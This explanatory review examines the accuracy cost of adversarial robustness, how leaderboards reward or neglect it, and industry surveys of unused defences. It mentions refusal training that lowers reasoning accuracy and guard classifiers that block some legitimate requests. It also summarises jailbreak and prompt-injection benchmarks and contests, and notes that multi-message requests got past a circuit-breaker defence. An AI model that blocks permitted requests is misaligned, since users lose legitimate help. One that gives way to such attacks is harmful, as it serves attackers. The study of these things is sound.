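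Unlike in the memorisation example, the film-review model performed poorly even on common inputs. It got only 86% of its training reviews right, which was lower than the ordinary model's accuracy on new reviews, and a larger network did not help.

Recent robust face-recognition models lose a similar amount of accuracy. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), an ordinary model scored 96.9% on one collection of celebrity faces and its robust counterpart scored 93.3%. On another collection, the scores were 91.2% and 83.4%. The second ordinary model had the advantage of earlier training on the first collection, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

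### The best robust models so far

Papers on robust models rarely give the score of an ordinary model for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models in the RobustBench ranking, the newest of which date from 2024. The table gives the most robust model on each test. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 categories instead of 10.

| Test and attack budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Difference in standard accuracy |
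|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 21.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 12.2 points |

Adversarial training accounts for only part of these differences, since the best ordinary models use other network designs and sometimes far more data. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary network of the same design, the average difference fell from 17.9 points to 8.5. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it fell from 12.0 points to 7.9 for the models with an exact match.

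Bunzel puts the best CIFAR-100 model 20.2 points below its ordinary counterpart, but this figure is probably wrong. It implies that the counterpart scores 95.34%, which is the score *VanillaBench* lists for the same network on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. A similar but smaller network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and the penalty relative to that network is 5.6 points.

The best robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has a standard accuracy only about two points below that of ordinary networks of the same family, which reach 95% to 96%. This comparison understates the accuracy given up, because the robust model builds on the record-setting network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, and the ordinary networks trained without them.

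The matched penalty is the right measure of what adversarial training does to accuracy. But a developer deploying a model can pick the best ordinary one, so the larger differences in the table are closer to what that developer gives up. Both the matched penalty and these larger differences have been shrinking. The difference between the average robust ImageNet model and the best ordinary model fell from 24.9 percentage points in 2019 (62.6% versus 87.5% standard accuracy) to 13.6 points in 2024 (77.4% versus 91.0%).

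### What the penalty does to a robot

Accuracy on individual images only weakly indicates how a machine will behave when it acts on a series of predictions. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One network recognises gestures on camera and switches the robot on or off. A second network uses laser scanner readings to choose one of seven movements.

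Researchers trained three versions of a robot's gesture network, against pixel changes of 0, 1 and 2 steps out of 255. Accuracy on held-out pictures was 98.4%, 92.8% and 71.9% respectively. They then ran each version on the robot in seven scenarios. The first two made two errors each, despite the 5.6-point difference in accuracy, but the third made 18, which made the robot unreliable.

For the laser network, they used the same layer-by-layer bounds as Jia and colleagues to guarantee that the robot would not choose to drive forward when an object was within 20 centimetres. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios. Networks with increasingly strict versions of the guarantee completed five, four and none. The first two failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those where the guarantee forbids it.

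Lechner and colleagues conclude that adversarial training made the robot worse overall. But the scenarios contained no attacker, so they measured how much performance the robot lost without measuring how well it was protected. An attacker could make the ordinary laser network drive towards an object 10 centimetres away, which the guarantee ruled out. The test was also small, with only seven scenarios. The results are good evidence that ordinary training works better for a robot that nobody attacks.

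Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer techniques had changed this in a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*. They trained 456 models for three tasks, trying larger networks, vision transformers, smoother units, different training settings, and a method that also disturbs the network's weights during training. In a driving simulator, most ordinary models completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. None of the models trained against the larger attacks could drive safely. On the laser task, wider networks gained a few points, but none with a guarantee reached the 80% accuracy the robot needs to work acceptably.

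Results were better for gesture recognition, where the strongest adversarial training raised the largest vision transformer's standard accuracy from 85.9% to 88.9% and its robust accuracy, measured on a different set of pictures, from 21% to 90%. The rise in standard accuracy is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so it may be chance, but there is no sign of a penalty. However, a much smaller transformer with ordinary training reached 94.1% standard accuracy, so the most accurate model available was still not a robust one.

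The 2022 study again concludes that the lost accuracy outweighs the benefits, this time by an order of magnitude. That figure compares the lost accuracy with the few points that the new techniques recovered, and does not account for the value of stopping attacks. However, Lechner and colleagues expect that combining several techniques could eventually close the gap.

### Can developers avoid the penalty?

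Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task has an unavoidable penalty because the attacker can make one class look like the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is possible with real pictures. For each picture in four datasets, they found the most similar picture from a different class and measured the largest difference in any pixel value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair differed by 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. The smallest ratio was about three, for photographs of house numbers, after they set aside three duplicate or very noisy pictures out of 73,257.

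They then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are this well separated. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each picture to the nearest class. If an attacker moves a picture by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays the same. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the change an attacker is usually allowed to make.

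The proof shows that a suitable classifier exists but not how to train one, because building it requires knowing every picture that a class could contain. The proof also assumes that new pictures are as well separated as those in the datasets. Pixel distance may also be a poor measure of how different pictures look to people. For example, an attack by Bartoldson and colleagues made a horse look like a dog. The argument is still a good reason to doubt that the artificial task describes real pictures, because Tsipras and colleagues' theorem requires an attack as large as the distance between the two classes' average values.

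Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for much of the remaining penalty. Their robust CIFAR-10 networks classified almost all training images correctly but only about 84% of new ones. They tried a standard remedy, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On images of house numbers, it raised one robust method's standard accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% and its robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% standard accuracy, so the penalty was 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped less, and the penalty was still over seven points.

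Extra data also improves both standard and robust accuracy. In 2019 Yair Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled pictures to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, used an ordinary classifier to predict their labels, and trained a robust model on the combined set. It reached about 90% standard accuracy, compared with about 85% for the previous leading robust model. Later groups replaced the unlabelled pictures with synthetic ones, which contributed to the 93.6% in the table above.

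Better training recipes have had similar effects. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) raised a transformer's standard accuracy on ImageNet from 62.3% to 69.1% and its robust accuracy from 28.8% to 34.6%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also reports improvements in both, although in one of its comparisons standard accuracy fell by 1.4% while robust accuracy rose. Both papers compare their recipes with other adversarial training, so their models can still have lower standard accuracy than models trained the ordinary way. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) put that gap at roughly 10% on ImageNet.

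Some newer methods correct each input at prediction time instead of changing the model's weights. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) tested this on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. CLIP had 59.7% standard accuracy on ImageNet and 1.2% robust accuracy at a budget of 1/255. Three kinds of adversarial training lowered standard accuracy to between 35% and 49%, and robust accuracy reached at most 21%. Correcting the input gave a much better tradeoff, with 43.7% robust accuracy, but it still lowered standard accuracy by 13 points, to 46.5%.

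*ATAC* (2025), another correction method for CLIP, reports almost no loss of standard accuracy. Under some strong attacks, its accuracy even matches or exceeds its accuracy on unaltered pictures. This is suspicious because an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so worst-case accuracy can never be higher than standard accuracy. The attacks in those tests therefore cannot have been the worst possible ones for the corrected system. Kurakin and colleagues encountered a similar problem in 2016, when a model learned to identify the correct label from traces that the attack left in the picture.

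### Distribution shift

Specialised methods for distribution shift often fail to beat ordinary training at all. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare the two. Each of its datasets contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A model trains on all domains but one, and its score is its accuracy on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned ordinary training as carefully as the specialised methods. Averaged over seven datasets, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point, which suggests that some earlier successes came from comparisons with poorly tuned ordinary models.

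WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications such as medical images from new hospitals, led to much the same conclusion in its first release. Most specialised methods did not improve on ordinary training. One exception was the worst-group objective of Sagawa and colleagues, which helped on a dataset of online comments but brought no clear gain in DomainBed. The results probably differ because the groups in the comments data, like those in Waterbirds, appear in the training set, so the method can give them more weight, which it cannot do for a domain the model has never seen.

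Large pretrained models have brought much bigger gains. When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, it compared the model with a ResNet-101 that had the same 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. On paintings, cartoons and other renderings of ImageNet objects, CLIP scored 88.9% and the ResNet 37.7%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares four CLIP models of the same design, whose failure rates on moderately distorted pictures range from 13.2% to 25.8%, and finds that selecting training data carefully helps more than using more of it.

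Protecting a model against an attacker does not automatically protect it against these shifts. In driving simulations by Lechner and colleagues, adversarial training caused more crashes in autumn and at night, conditions missing from the training data.

A developer who tunes an ordinary model well, or starts from a good pretrained one, therefore has little reason to add a specialised method for unfamiliar domains. But if the developer knows in advance which groups the model performs badly on and can label them, the worst-group objective can bring large gains, and ignoring it may leave a real problem unsolved.

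### Language models

Making a language model safer can make it worse at legitimate tasks or lead it to refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found that training models that reason before they answer to refuse harmful requests made them safer but less accurate on reasoning problems. They call this loss the safety tax. Accuracy fell more when the training examples were brief refusals than when they included reasoning, so the size of the loss depends partly on how developers prepare the data.

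Other methods appear to reduce standard performance much less. In 2024 Andy Zou and colleagues trained models so that their internal representations break down when the models start to produce harmful text. Scores on general capability tests fell by less than 1%. But people later got past this defence by spreading a harmful request over several messages, so the small loss in performance came with incomplete protection, as in the early ImageNet study.

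Separate guard classifiers do not make the main model's answers worse, so users lose only the legitimate requests that the classifiers block. Anthropic's latest system blocks about one in 2,000 legitimate requests. By comparison, the average robust ImageNet classifier makes about one extra error for every 12 ordinary pictures.

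## Do leaderboards reward developers for leaving robustness out?

A small loss of accuracy can move a model far down a ranking, because the leading models score almost the same. On Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model scores 99.5% and the median one 98.9%, according to the figures Bunzel used. Losing 0.6 points would take the best model to the middle of the list. None of the 186 robust models in Bunzel's comparison reaches the median of the ordinary ranking for its dataset. A developer who wants a high place on such a list therefore has a reason to avoid adversarial training. It is harder to establish whether developers have acted on it.

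### What an accuracy ranking leaves out

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) applies the economic idea of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product, to leaderboards and the people who use language models. It treats a leaderboard as a consumer that benefits only from a model's rank, whereas users benefit directly from accuracy and also from low running costs and robustness.

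Any rise in accuracy helps users, but it improves a model's rank only if the model overtakes another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which a very simple model gets 78%, an older neural network 81% and a large modern one 92%. A small model that is cheap to run and gets 85% would suit many users, but it would be far from first place, so the leaderboard gives developers no reason to build it.

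Most rankings also leave out the compute a model uses to make predictions. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, led several tasks at a time when researchers could use it only through a restricted service. This omission helps randomised smoothing, which uses most of its compute at prediction. Robust models rank lower because they are less accurate, rather than because they use more compute.

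A model typically doesn't rank higher on a leaderboard for resisting adversarial examples or coping with distribution shift. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards require developers to report figures such as model size, speed, energy use and performance on the worst-off group. Each user could then weight these figures and rank the models again.

### Effort goes to what earns a reward

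An older economic argument explains how people can come to neglect work that isn't measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

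The same reasoning applies to a developer who divides effort between standard accuracy (t₁) and robustness (t₂). Suppose each unit of effort earns a reward of α₁ or α₂, and the cost C depends only on the total. The developer then maximises

$$\alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

Moving one unit of effort from robustness to accuracy leaves the cost unchanged and changes the reward by α₁ − α₂. If α₁ is larger, the developer gains most by putting all effort into accuracy. In this simple version, even a substantial reward for robustness has no effect on the developer's choice unless it at least matches the reward for accuracy. Real developers would be less likely to put all their effort into one goal, because early work on a neglected problem usually achieves more than further work on a familiar one.

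The argument depends on robustness and leaderboard accuracy competing for the same effort. Adversarial training fits this condition well because it takes extra compute and can lower standard accuracy. Extra training data is a poor fit because it helps both standard and robust accuracy.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can reduce the problem by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Similarly, a separate team can build the classifiers that guard a language model without changing the model's answers to benchmark questions, so a capability ranking gives a developer little reason to leave them out.

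### How much weight would change the winner?

Suppose model A has 95% standard accuracy and 5% robust accuracy, while model B has 88% and 60%. A ranking by standard accuracy puts A first. Now let robust accuracy carry a share w of the total score:

$$S_A = 95(1-w) + 5w = 95 - 90w \qquad S_B = 88(1-w) + 60w = 88 - 28w$$

B wins once 62w is more than 7, which means a weight above 11.3%. In general, if the robust model gives up a points of standard accuracy and gains g points of robust accuracy, it wins when

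$$w > \frac{a}{a+g}$$

Real models give a wide range of results. Carlini's *Initial Query*, a test question for language models, contains a copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table from about 2024. The ordinary model in it has 94.78% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The table below compares that model with two robust models from the same copy. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it uses Bunzel's figures and assumes that the best ordinary models also have 0% robust accuracy.

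| Robust model | Standard accuracy given up | Robust accuracy gained | Weight needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model B | 7.0 points | 55.0 points | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training from 2018 | 7.6 points | 44.0 points | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10, leader in about 2024 | 1.5 points | 71.1 points | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, most robust model | 21.0 points | 44.8 points | 31.9% |
| ImageNet, most robust model | 12.2 points | 62.1 points | 16.4% |

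The 2.1% comes from a comparison that favors the robust model, which is larger than the ordinary one and was trained on 50 million extra synthetic images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison would need a weight of about 7% against the best ordinary model.

If every error does equal harm, w is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. One input in nine would be a high share for most systems. But an error an attacker chooses can do far more damage than an ordinary one, so a sensible weight may be much higher than the share of altered inputs.

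### An arms race over rank

Developers can also raise a model's score without making it better in general, for instance by training it on practice questions in the test's format. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) analysed this tuning, often called benchmaxxing, as a game.

The designer of the benchmark moves first and announces how the testing will work. The developers then choose, all at the same time, how much effort to spend on tuning for that benchmark. Developer i has a model of capability θᵢ, which the other developers know but the designer does not. With effort eᵢ, the model scores v(θᵢ, eᵢ). The developer receives a reward R that depends on the model's rank and pays a cost c for the effort:

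$$U_i = R_{\mathrm{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

Chen and colleagues assume that a more capable model scores higher for the same effort and that extra effort brings diminishing gains. They also assume that catching up gets no easier for a weaker model at higher scores, and that each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the last.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only their own effort. In any such equilibrium, the models rank by capability and no developer does any tuning. The developer in last place gains nothing from tuning that leaves the model last, so they stop. The next developer up can then keep their place without tuning, so they stop too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the top.

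This peaceful outcome survives only if overtaking never pays. For every rank r below first, the cost of overtaking must be at least as large as the extra reward:

$$c(e_r^{\mathrm{req}}) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r$$

Here e labeled "req" is the least tuning that would lift model r above the model ahead of it. If the condition fails for even one pair, the game has no equilibrium.

Suppose first place is worth $10 million more than second, and the developer in second place could overtake the leader by spending $100,000. That developer will spend it, and the former leader will then spend more to get ahead again. Spending rises until one of them stops tuning. The winner can then save money by tuning less, but this makes overtaking cheap again, so spending starts to rise again.

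The paper's abstract states that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but the theorem applies only where the gap in rewards exceeds the cost of overtaking. Chen and colleagues expect this where models have very similar scores, as on old tests that most models pass and new ones that most fail. The theorem also covers only developers who each settle on one level of effort, so an equilibrium in which they choose their effort at random might still exist.

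Their solution is tune-before-test, a protocol that Zhang and others proposed in 2025. The benchmark's designer trains every submitted model on the same amount of benchmark data before testing it. This brings all the models closer to the highest scores they can reach, so further private tuning adds little. With enough shared tuning, the effort of overtaking a competitor outweighs the reward at every rank. Developers then have no reason to tune privately, and the models rank in order of capability.

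To test their assumptions, Chen and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on nine benchmarks, including Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They used a model's size as a stand-in for its capability. They fitted a curve to each model's accuracy as training went on, then calculated how much extra training would change the models' ranking. Without shared tuning, 18 extra steps of eight examples each were enough, but after 3,000 steps of shared tuning, a developer would need 384,668 extra steps.

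The second number comes from extending the curves more than a hundred times beyond the actual training, so only its rough size is meaningful. The models also belong to one family and differ greatly in size, whereas rival companies' models may be much closer in capability. The protocol requires the designer to use extra compute, and a company that keeps its model's weights private would have to cooperate.

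The game models benchmark-specific tuning and does not directly address robustness. It has no attacker and represents a model's overall quality as a single number. Tune-before-test would not improve a robust model's rank unless the benchmark included attacks. An arms race over rank could still take staff and compute away from robustness, as one would expect from the multitask argument, but Chen and colleagues did not measure this.

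### Choosing the tests

Whoever assembles a benchmark also influences which model wins by choosing its tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked about 55 models by their scores on only some of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different results for the top three places. On five tasks from Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle long inputs, four different models came first.

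None of these tasks involved an attacker, but the invented models A and B show that a robust model's rank can depend on a seemingly minor choice about how to add an attack to a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark averages eight ordinary tests, and each model's own score is the same on all of them. If the designer replaces one test with an attack, B, the robust model, wins by 84.5 to 83.75. If the designer adds the attack as a ninth test instead, A wins by 85.0 to 84.9.

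Researchers cannot easily avoid a benchmark that doesn't suit their method. Dehghani and colleagues describe reviewers who criticise papers for omitting a familiar dataset or not beating the best score on it. The group also checked the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them reported results on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Dehghani and colleagues worry that a new approach will struggle against older ones that researchers have spent years adjusting to the same tests. A robust method faces this problem and also has an accuracy penalty.

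### A ranking for robustness

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy and lists standard accuracy beside it. If rankings influence what developers work on, this one should have led some of them to work on robust methods.

RobustBench's rules exclude defences that make attacks fail without making the model much safer. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that have usable gradients, always give the same answer to the same input, and do not run an optimisation process during prediction. These rules make fair testing possible, but they also exclude randomised smoothing and some methods that correct an input before classifying it. Submitters must have a public paper about their model and share its trained weights with the organisers, who run the attacks themselves.

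The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. With so little information, Square Attack should not succeed where the others failed, so AutoAttack issues a warning if it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

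The organisers added this warning after testing a defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, and Square Attack, run from 30 random starting points, reduced it to 7.4%. Four other published defences in the 2024 copy of the table score below 2%. RobustBench's clearest achievement is probably exposing such failures.

The ranking has also grown. In 2021 it had 101 entries across the four combinations of dataset and attack that Bunzel later studied. By July 2026 it had 186, none newer than 2024. The main CIFAR-10 list went from 63 to 98 and the ImageNet list from 6 to 30. But the organisers collected many of these models from published papers, so the count does not measure how much work the ranking prompted.

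Scores do not clearly show that RobustBench sped up progress either. Under AutoAttack, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.0% for the 2018 model from Mądry and colleagues. It had reached 65.9% by October 2020, when Croce and colleagues first presented RobustBench, and 75.3% by 2024. About 70% of the improvement came before RobustBench existed. Later gains were harder to achieve, as the scaling laws for robustness would predict, so the slowdown does not prove that RobustBench had no effect.

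Ranking models by robust accuracy alone ignores differences in standard accuracy, the reverse of the problem with ordinary rankings. In the 2024 copy, the leader has 93.27% standard accuracy and 71.07% robust accuracy. The third-place model, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has 95.19% and 69.71%. The leader is the better choice only if robust accuracy gets more than 59% of the weight in an average of the two.

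RobustBench's main lists also measure robustness only to small changes in pixels, so developers can neglect other attacks without losing rank. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Dai and colleagues, who tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths. When they counted the worst result for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

There is little sign that the RobustBench ranking led companies to deploy robust models. The organisers offer more than 80 trained models for free, and a programmer can load one with two lines of code. A company that could use one would pay nothing for adversarial training. Yet the uses that Croce and colleagues list are all in research, such as testing new attacks. Three years after RobustBench appeared, Mink and colleagues found almost no defences in use among the practitioners they interviewed. This is weak evidence against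 the ranking, because few companies need to sort tiny photographs into ten categories, and adapting a free model to another task takes work.

### What developers publish with a new model

Language model developers choose which results to announce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that almost all leading developers publish scores on capability benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), but few publish results on benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar qualities. According to AI News, a trade publication, most cells in the report's table of these safety and fairness benchmarks are empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 has a score on StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists jailbreaks.

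Missing attack results matter because good behaviour in normal use is a poor guide to behaviour under attack. Several leading models earned ratings of "good" or "very good" on the AILuminate safety benchmark under ordinary conditions, but Stanford HAI reports that every model tested did worse when people tried to jailbreak it.

A developer with an empty cell may still have run tests. Companies also describe their own attack tests in system cards (the documents that accompany a new model) and in separate papers, such as those on Anthropic's classifiers. These results are hard to compare because each company picks its own attacks and decides what counts as a success. Before AutoAttack, researchers who tested their own image classifiers had the same freedom, and many overestimated how robust their defences were.

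### Public contests for jailbreaks and prompt injections

Several public benchmarks now make the comparison possible. Talluri lists HarmBench, which covers 18 attack methods and 33 models, and JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful behaviours and a growing collection of jailbreaks. AgentDojo uses 97 tasks and 629 attack cases to test prompt injection against AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of the tasks without an attack and 45% under attack. Publishing both numbers lets users decide how much weight to give each, much as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend.

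In 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people made about 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5 that November, it compared the model with rivals on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, and Claude did best. So at least one large developer believed a robustness result could help sell a model. It is unclear from the announcement whether the prospect of a good result changed how Anthropic trained the model.

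Developers can also tune a model to a fixed list of jailbreaks, in the way Chen and colleagues describe. They can train it to refuse the 100 behaviours in a public set without protecting it much against new wording. Live contests are harder to prepare for because the attackers keep changing their approach. Nobody seems to have compared what developers spent on defences before and after these rankings appeared.

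### Does leaving robustness out cause neglect?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky write that leaderboards do not necessarily encourage brittle models, but they see brittleness as a common side effect of ranking models on so few qualities. Their examples show that developers will also work on qualities that don't improve a model's rank. Developers built DistilBERT, a compact language model, because cheap models are useful. It is 40% smaller and 60% faster than the model it imitates and keeps 97% of that model's language ability.

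Users may demand robustness less than they demand speed or low prices. A customer notices a slow or expensive model at once, but may not discover that a model is easy to attack until someone attacks it. If customers don't visibly demand robustness, a leaderboard that omits it could have more influence on what developers do.

The best evidence would come from a popular ranking that started to count robustness. The closest example is SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. Early models gave an answer even when the passage did not contain one, so the organisers released a second version in 2018 that included unanswerable questions. Researchers kept competing on SQuAD until, according to Dehghani and colleagues, they were chasing hundredths of a percentage point. Evidently, developers will work on a weakness once it affects their score. But this weakness appeared in ordinary use, and correcting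 it took far less extra compute than adversarial training does.

Leaderboards cannot directly explain every case in which developers neglect robustness. For example, some of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed work on in-house sales forecasts, which no public leaderboard ranks. Leaderboards could influence these developers only through the ready-made models and training methods they borrow from researchers who do compete.

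## What do studies of companies say about why robust methods go unused?

In several studies, researchers asked developers and security staff how their companies protect machine learning models. Most of the answers had little to do with computing power. Many developers did not know about attacks on models or did not expect any, and those who mentioned cost usually meant working hours, expert salaries or lost accuracy.

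### How few companies protect their models

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations in 11 fields, including cybersecurity, healthcare and food processing. The interviewers, who worked at Microsoft, chose organisations that had already invested a good deal in machine learning, and 18 of the 28 had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

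All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only six, all of them large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning. Raff and colleagues describe these six as ready to build robust models, but Siva Kumar and colleagues mention no particular defence. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their models against such attacks.

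A talk given the next year seems to confirm this result but probably repeats it. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, cited a recent survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Anderson also worked at Microsoft, and Siva Kumar and colleagues state in their introduction that 25 of their 28 organisations, or 89%, lacked the right tools. (That count apparently includes three government organisations that had not answered the question properly.)

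The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten answers were poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, six were theft of the model, and only two were adversarial examples. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing mainly protect against adversarial examples, so a company that worries about poisoning or theft has little reason to adopt either method, even if it needed much less compute.

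Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, asked 83 practitioners which defences they had used. Up to half had used general measures such as access control or cleaning the training data. Only a few had used adversarial training, although more knew about it in theory. Very few had used any of the software libraries on the questionnaire, which included CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Developers can use these three to attack their own models, and all three are free, so price does not explain why so few had tried them.

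### Many developers do not know about the attacks

Boenisch and colleagues described four kinds of attack in their questionnaire, including poisoning and adversarial examples. About a quarter of the respondents had never heard of any of them. Awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning but not with level of degree. Only 30% had learned about security or privacy in machine learning at university. Two-thirds said securing their models was important, but they were no better informed than the rest.

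Security staff can be just as unaware. Only five of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Ordinary training with popular tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch doesn't protect models from these attacks. Many security analysts assumed that the tools did, perhaps because large companies publish them and usually test their ordinary software for weaknesses.

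Mink and colleagues looked into why developers don't learn about the attacks. Their interviewees mostly learned what a project, a course or a company rule required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. None of the interviewees had come across attacks on models in an online course, but three had at university. Those three could each name a threat to a real system, but none could describe a specific defence.

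Research papers were one of the main sources on the subject, but many developers find them hard to use. One interviewee guessed that about one practitioner in ten could read them. Other interviewees had heard of attacks through podcasts and blogs, which tend to cover attacks in more detail than remedies.

Practitioners who know about attacks on machine learning seem to take more precautions. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), and the 40 who said they knew about such attacks reported significantly more protective measures than the others. Their knowledge may have led them to take precautions, or they may have learned about attacks because their job was to guard against them. The measures on the questionnaire included documentation and incident response plans, so the result does not show that informed developers choose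 adversarial training.

### Others think an attack is unlikely

Half of the people Grosse and colleagues surveyed thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely, and 17% thought it was likely. They had little reason to worry based on past experience. About 17% said someone or something had already got around one of their systems, but only five people described what the researchers counted as an attack on machine learning. Three of these cases involved misleading a trained model. Two of those three concerned self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had misled the models on purpose.

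The survey also briefly described attacks without naming them and asked respondents why each would or would not matter to them. Forty-nine people gave reasons why adversarial examples would not. The most common were that no attacker could reach the data (11), that the attack did not apply to their use of the model (10) and that nobody would have a motive (7). One respondent who worked with podcasts said that several distributors stored each recording, so an attacker would have to alter the copies at more than one of them.

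Some of these judgements are probably right, but others are based on a mistake. Five people argued that adversarial examples did not matter because their training data was good or well protected, but these attacks do not involve tampering with the training data.

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) reports similar answers from longer interviews with 15 people at European firms with fewer than 200 employees. The researchers asked each person to draw how data passed through a project and then mark where an attacker might interfere. Seven of the 15 doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. One, who worked in medicine, could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the model.

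Nine thought they already had something that worked as a defence. Some of these measures, such as having people check the data or retraining the model regularly, may make an attack harder, but the companies had often introduced them to improve the product. Five of the 15 did not bring up attacks on machine learning until the interviewers did.

Perceived risk also predicts how much companies protect their systems. Grosse and colleagues found more protective measures where respondents had already encountered an attack, expected one, or worked for an organisation with more experience of machine learning. Organisation size made no significant difference. If money were the main obstacle, larger organisations should have more protection, but many of the measures in the survey cost little, so this is only weak evidence about expensive ones. In the Microsoft interviews, however, all six organisations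 that were ready to assign staff were large companies or government bodies.

### Nobody's job

Mink and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happens inside companies. They advertised their interviews as paid work on the freelancing platform Upwork, at $89 for 90 minutes, and left out any mention of security to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it. They first asked the 21 interviewees about their training, team and current project, then about security in general. They waited until the end to explain attacks on machine learning and ask what obstacles a defence would face.

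Only one of the 21 had tested a model for vulnerability to attacks before release, and none monitored one for attacks afterwards. Several did test for ordinary mistakes, and one promised colleagues a treat if they could find an input that broke the model. Typing in strange inputs by hand can uncover bugs, but it is unlikely to uncover the tiny, coordinated changes that an attack algorithm computes.

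Another interviewee compared incoming data with data from a month earlier. This might reveal a large poisoning attack but would probably miss a handful of adversarial examples. A company without suitable monitoring can therefore suffer attacks without noticing them and conclude that it faces little risk. One of the people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed was not concerned about poisoning because the company had not seen much abuse, even though users could upload their own pictures to its service.

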